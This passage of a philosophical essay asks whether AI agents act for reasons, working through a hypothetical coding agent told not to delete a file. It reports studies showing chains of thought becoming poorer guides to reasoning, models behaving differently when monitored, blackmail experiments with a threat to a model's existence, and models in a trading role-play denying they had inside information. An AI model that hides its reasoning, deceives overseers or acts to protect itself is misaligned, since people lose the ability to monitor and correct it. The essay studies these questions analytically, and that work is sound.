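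The trend will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that models better at predicting text, before any further training, also reason better without a chain of thought. Some later stages of training can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. Neither ability perfectly predicts how hard a model is to monitor, but together these findings suggest that written reasoning will become a poorer guide as models become more intelligent.

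This weakens the argument that an important goal should leave a trace in the text. That argument was fairly plausible for the 2025 models that Macar and colleagues studied. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing anything down can presumably also take account of a threat to its existence without writing that down. METR's conclusion would be even harder to reach with such a model, because the investigators had no experiment to rely on if the chains of thought left out the motive.

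Experiments that change a model's instructions depend less on what the model writes. The DeepMind team could see whether Gemini complied without reading its reasoning. But such experiments are informative only if the model behaves the same way outside them, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute also found that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

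## What each account requires of an AI system

Nadia asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on her computer, to clear the old files out of a folder and then produce this month's invoices. She tells it not to delete prices.csv. The invoicing program happens to read its prices from that file. The agent writes a command that deletes forty files but not prices.csv.

The agent's chain of thought mentions both the ban and the invoices, and either one would favour leaving the file alone. Suppose the agent left it alone only because of the ban. Accounts of acting for a reason differ on what this requires of the agent, and on some accounts it may not be possible for a language model.

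### Asking the agent

On Anscombe's account, the ban is the operative reason if the agent knows, without observing itself, that it is leaving the file out because Nadia forbade deleting it. So Nadia could ask the agent why it is leaving the file out. If it answers "Because you told me not to delete it", that may seem to show that the ban is the operative reason.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives an argument against trusting such answers when they come afterwards. The internal state of a language model depends only on its fixed parameters and the text it has processed so far. His argument applies this to a guessing game:

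1. A user shows the model ten options, tells it to choose one secretly, and has it reply only "DONE".
2. The text up to this point is the same in every run, so the model's state is the same too.
3. The user then asks which option the model chose. Because the model picks partly at random among likely answers, it says 7 in one run and 3 in another.
4. Nothing distinguished these runs until the final answer, so "I chose 7" can't be a report of an earlier choice of 7.

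Shkolnikov tried this with two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and their answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt told them that their secret choice was option 8, they assigned it a probability of about 99.9 per cent. So the models can keep a secret choice once the text contains one. When the prompt supplied a choice and a reason for it, the models repeated that reason. They also explained choices that a random draw had produced, much as people explained choosing photographs they hadn't chosen.

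Anscombe could reply that practical knowledge is not a report of an earlier inner event, but she also thinks that someone acting for a reason could give that reason if asked at the time. If we had asked the model in the guessing game for its number straight after "DONE", it would have said 7 in some runs and 3 in others from exactly the same state, whereas a person who had chosen 7 would have said 7 each time.

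The coding agent is in a better position, because its command was already in the text when Nadia asked about it. The text shows what the agent did, but perhaps not why. Nadia would learn more by interrupting it halfway and telling it that she has lifted the ban. After that, it could no longer be leaving the file out because she forbids deleting it, but it could still be leaving it out for the sake of the invoices.

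A plan the agent wrote beforehand would also be better evidence than a later explanation. Like the shopper's list, it can have one mark of practical knowledge, since if the plan is to keep prices.csv and the command deletes it, the mistake is in the command. But the agent must also be carrying out the plan, and in the blackmail experiments, some declarations in a chain of thought made almost no difference to what followed.

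### One cause or two

On Davidson's account, the ban is the operative reason if a corresponding state of the agent causes it, in the right way, to leave out the file. The condition "in the right way" matters here too. Suppose the agent did put prices.csv in its command, but had earlier opened the file because Nadia mentioned it, and her computer refuses to delete open files. The ban would then have saved the file, but the agent would not have left it alone because of the ban. If instead the model strongly favoured deleting the file but a random draw produced a command without it, the file would survive by luck.

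If we set such accidents aside, the obvious experiment is to remove each consideration in turn. Suppose it gives these results:

| Nadia forbids deletion | The invoices need the file | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Leaves the file |
| No | Yes | Leaves the file |
| Yes | No | Leaves the file |
| No | No | Deletes the file |

Either consideration is enough to make the agent protect the file, but we still don't know which one led it to do so when both were present. With the man who went shopping for avocados, we could solve this by keeping him from looking at his list. But the agent has already read about both the ban and the invoices, so researchers would have to intervene inside the model to block the influence of the invoices while leaving everything else unchanged. This is possible only if the two influences are separable.

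*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon 1990) argues that in some networks, beliefs and desires are not distinct states. Its example is Alice, who, like Amelie with her trip to Chicago, has two reasons to go to her office: she wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. On the common-sense view, only her wish to talk to the assistant may have caused her to go. This requires the two wishes to be distinct states, so that one can be active while the other is idle.

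Ramsey and his colleagues trained a small artificial neural network to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and it stored what it learned in the strengths of the connections between them. Every judgement used many of these connections, and each connection helped to store many sentences. Ramsey and his colleagues concluded that it "simply makes no sense to ask" whether the network's representation of one particular sentence played a causal role in a judgement. They argued that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as common sense understands them.

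They did not claim that human memory works like this, and they conceded that a hidden but separable code inside such networks would seriously undermine their argument. Current language models are much larger than their network, and Shkolnikov cites work in which researchers recovered some of a model's knowledge from its internal activity, or affected its behaviour by altering that activity. This work suggests that some things in a model are separable, but it does not suggest that the ban and the invoices are.

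The argument is a problem only for causal readings of "because". It assumes that whether Alice went to see her assistant or to send e-mail depends on which wish caused her to go. Campbell (1993), in *Reasons, Causes, and Eliminative Materialism*, makes a similar point against Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires. A better causal theory can replace such talk only if the talk is itself a causal theory. Sehon denies that it is, so he, like Anscombe, can say that Alice went to see her assistant no matter how her brain stores her wishes.

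Even causal readings may apply to a network whose representations are not separate parts of it. Egan (1995) argues in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that such representations can still be causes. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the disease although the complicated chemical structure that realises it may be of no special interest to biochemists. She also mentions a simple network in which one representation can be added or removed even though it is spread across many connections.

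This is a good reply to the claim that spread-out representations have no effects. It helps less with Nadia's agent, where we want to know which of two representations had an effect. The ban and the invoices might both feed into one state that amounts to "leave this file alone". If both contributed to that state, a causalist can say that the agent acted on both. If either would have produced the same state in the same way, there may be no fact about which one did.

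### Defining intention

Ginet and Wilson would look for whether the agent intended this particular command to comply with the ban. The agent could expect the command to keep the invoices working without intending it to do so. Applying their idea to a machine requires knowing what it is for a machine to intend something. Computer scientists have tried to define this, but *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a consensus definition an open problem and cites a well-known textbook that describes the attempt as "the road to hell".

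Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start from a simple thought. If Alice's plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer bother to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. More generally, an agent that follows a policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ such that:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y guaranteed

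"Guaranteed" means that the outcomes in Y stay as they would be under π. Y must also be minimal, so that no smaller set would do, because otherwise side effects would count as intended. In one of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, look good and pay less tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but not the newsletter she also receives.

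To apply this to Nadia's agent, we can suppose that it values obeying the ban at 5, working invoices at 5, and an extra file in the folder at −1. Leaving the file is then worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Deleting it would be worth only 5 if that broke either the ban or the invoices but not both. If deleting it broke neither, it would be worth 10, which is more than leaving the file. So the smallest set that satisfies the definition contains both outcomes, and the agent counts as intending both.

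That may be right for an agent that acts on both reasons. But the definition gives the same result for any agent with these values, so it would count Amelie as going to Chicago to see Steve as well as Carol. It identifies what matters to an agent when it chooses, whereas Davidson wanted to know which of the things that mattered to Amelie she acted on.

Ward and colleagues also discuss Louis, a nervous driver who plans to kill his uncle, loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The definition correctly implies that Louis didn't intend this, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. The climber's case is harder because he knows exactly whom he is holding. To get his case right, we must first say that his slip was not a decision, but that is what causalists were trying to explain.

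In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno (2024) develops a formal account inspired by Anscombe and denies that intentions are causes. He says that events "listen" to their causes, while actions "listen" to some of their effects. Sport, for example, makes people fit and wins some of them medals. Since the two effects occur together, we can't tell by watching which one an athlete is training for. Compagno calls this the fundamental problem of inferring people's ends. He proposes interfering with one of the effects. If we ban athletes from competitions and they train as often as before, this is evidence that medals were not among their reasons.

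He insists that this is not an ordinary causal experiment, because medals don't cause training. But on Davidson's view, the causes are the athlete's wish for medals and her belief that training will win them, not the medals themselves. Banning her from competitions changes that belief.

The two accounts lead to opposite conclusions about Nadia's agent. The agent still leaves the file alone if we only lift the ban or only make the invoices independent of the file, so by Compagno's test neither the ban nor the invoices were among its reasons. Ward and colleagues count both as intended because the agent behaves differently when we make both changes at once. Neither method can identify an agent that acts on the ban and has the invoices as a backup reason.

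They also differ less about causes than they seem to. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's model of the world. The theorem concerns the decision's effects, while Davidson's claim was about its causes, so a non-causalist could accept the theorem.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the definition by Ward and colleagues and applies it to the design of a system, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's structure. This could be useful to a regulator, but the reason for a system's design can differ from the system's reason for a particular action. An agent designed to obey bans could still have spared the file on this occasion for the sake of the invoices.

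### Reading goals off behaviour

Sehon would ask which goal makes the best sense of what the agent does across many situations. Nadia could forbid it to delete a useless file and see whether it obeys. She could also switch the invoicing program to a file called rates.csv and see whether the agent spares that file without being told to. If it does both, it has both goals, and she needs subtler evidence about why it spared prices.csv. An agent that spared the file for the invoices might check that it contained this month's prices, while one that was only obeying her would have no need to open it.

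This method depends on knowing what the agent believes. Suppose it deletes a file that Nadia told it last week to keep. It may give little weight to bans, or it may think this one has lapsed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that calling a model's behaviour strategic deception requires claims about both its beliefs and its goals. They think this is difficult at best, and that for current models there may be no determinate answer. When we interpret people, we also have to work out both, but we can assume a good deal about what people generally want and notice. It is less clear what we can assume about a model, especially one that may be playing a role.

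A test by Ward and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. They asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. By their definition, this suggests that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. But they also suggest that the added sentence may have changed GPT-4's beliefs, by naming the explosive and so revealing what the instructions were for, or its goals, by making it care more about avoiding harm.

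Even when a model is told its goal, the goal may not work as one. Shkolnikov had the same two models play Alpha, an automated trader that has bought shares on a confidential tip, and measured how strongly they favoured denying that they had received inside information. Telling them that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns made them favour denial more. When denial would cost Alpha its profits, the increase was 3 percentage points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because the models did not reliably register which answer would cost money. Still, if the objective were working as a goal, it should not make the models favour denial more when denial would lose money.

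### Whose objective is it?

Suppose the ban did cause the agent to leave the file alone, and in the right way. For Shkolnikov, this counts as agency only if the objective of obeying Nadia was the agent's own. He defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system, and compares this to Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely rationalises an action and the reason for which someone performs it.

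His trading experiment shows why he thinks causes are not enough. When Alpha's manager didn't already know about the tip, Gemma was 33 percentage points more likely to deny having inside information, and Qwen was 13 points more likely. So the chance to mislead her influenced both models, although the size of the effect depended heavily on how he worded the question. But he had supplied Alpha's role and circumstances, and training might have supplied the rest. He compares such a model to a person reading out a misleading script somebody else wrote. He knows of no experiment that shows a deceptive objective to be a model's own.

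This goes well beyond Davidson, who required only that a person's attitudes cause her action, not that they originate in her. If Nadia's assistant had spared the file because Nadia told him to, he would have acted for that reason even though the instruction was hers. Shkolnikov also grants that bacteria and Venus flytraps can have objectives of their own, though those objectives came from evolution. So an objective can come from outside a system and still belong to it, and he needs to explain why training and instructions are different from evolution.

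Shkolnikov makes a stronger point when he distinguishes a model from its harness, the ordinary software that passes it instructions, runs its commands and makes it try again when it fails. Nadia's harness might block every attempt to delete a protected file. That would explain why prices.csv survived, whatever the model's reasons were. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face shows this difficulty, because the task supplied the agents' objective and the harness kept them working on it.

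Agent-causalists require the system itself to cause its decision. It is hard to see what a language model could contribute beyond its state and a random draw. Even if it could contribute more, its reason would depend on what it intended, as Ruth's did.

### Do models respond to reasons at all?

A simple program with a list of protected files would also have left prices.csv alone. It would have complied with the ban, but it would hardly have done so for a reason. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports that some philosophers think all current AI systems likewise act only in accordance with reasons. Others think a sufficiently complex system could be a moral agent.

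Keshet argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (June 2026) that language models don't evaluate reasons or recognise them as reasons. In his view, a random selection from likely words is not a choice. He thinks a model's words have meaning only for us, just as a thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. He doesn't consider chains of thought an exception, since a model produces them by the same method.

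In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) claims that current models "arguably" respond to reasons, at least weakly. Following the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, she requires only that, in some alternative situation, a system could recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. Her evidence is that models have to balance being helpful, honest and harmless, which no fixed rule can do for them. She compares this to judging a friend's mediocre novel, where one can't be both perfectly honest and perfectly kind.

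Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but his argument from how models work doesn't show that they lack reasons. One could also describe a person's decision in terms of nerve cells, without mentioning reasons, and it wouldn't follow that she had none. He also points out that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, but so do many people. Sekatskaya's standard is too easy to meet. Nadia's agent seems to pass because it deletes the file when neither the ban nor the invoices protect it, but the program with a list would also delete the file if someone took it off the list. The difference between them must lie in recognising a reason, which Keshet denies that models do.

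Smith and colleagues consider a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. It may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. We could test the coding agent in a similar way. Nadia might write "Don't delete prices.csv until Friday" and run the agent on Saturday, or leave the ban in an old e-mail addressed to somebody else. An agent that still spares the file is probably reacting to the words, while one that takes account of the date and the addressee is responding to what gives the ban its force. The second result would distinguish the agent from the program with a list, but it would not show that the ban means anything *to* the agent, in Keshet's sense.

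### Prediction, repair and blame

Nadia may not need to settle all this if she only wants to predict what the agent will do. For that, its behaviour in varied situations is the best guide, and backup reasons matter as much as operative ones. She can see from the four results in the table that prices.csv is safe as long as either the ban or the invoices protect it. She would gain little by learning which of them the agent acted on last month.

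The agent's developers need to know more if they want to repair it. If it ignores a ban on another file, they have to find out whether the ban never influenced the model, something else outweighed it, or the harness failed to pass it on. These are causal questions, but not always questions about motives. Smith and colleagues note that developers can measure a model's tendency to flatter people, and train it to flatter less, without deciding whether it intends to mislead anyone. They think motives matter more when a model might be working against the repair, because it could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

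On blame, Keshet holds that responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use these systems. If he is right, and the agent deletes a file that Nadia told it to keep, we should ask what the agent's developers knew and why they released it. They can answer Anscombe's question "Why?", though their answers may be no more honest than Adrian's. Meeting Sekatskaya's weaker standard doesn't by itself make the agent blameworthy, since she thinks free agency also requires a character that stays stable over time. An agent could therefore leave a file alone for a reason without being the kind of agent that deserves praise for it.
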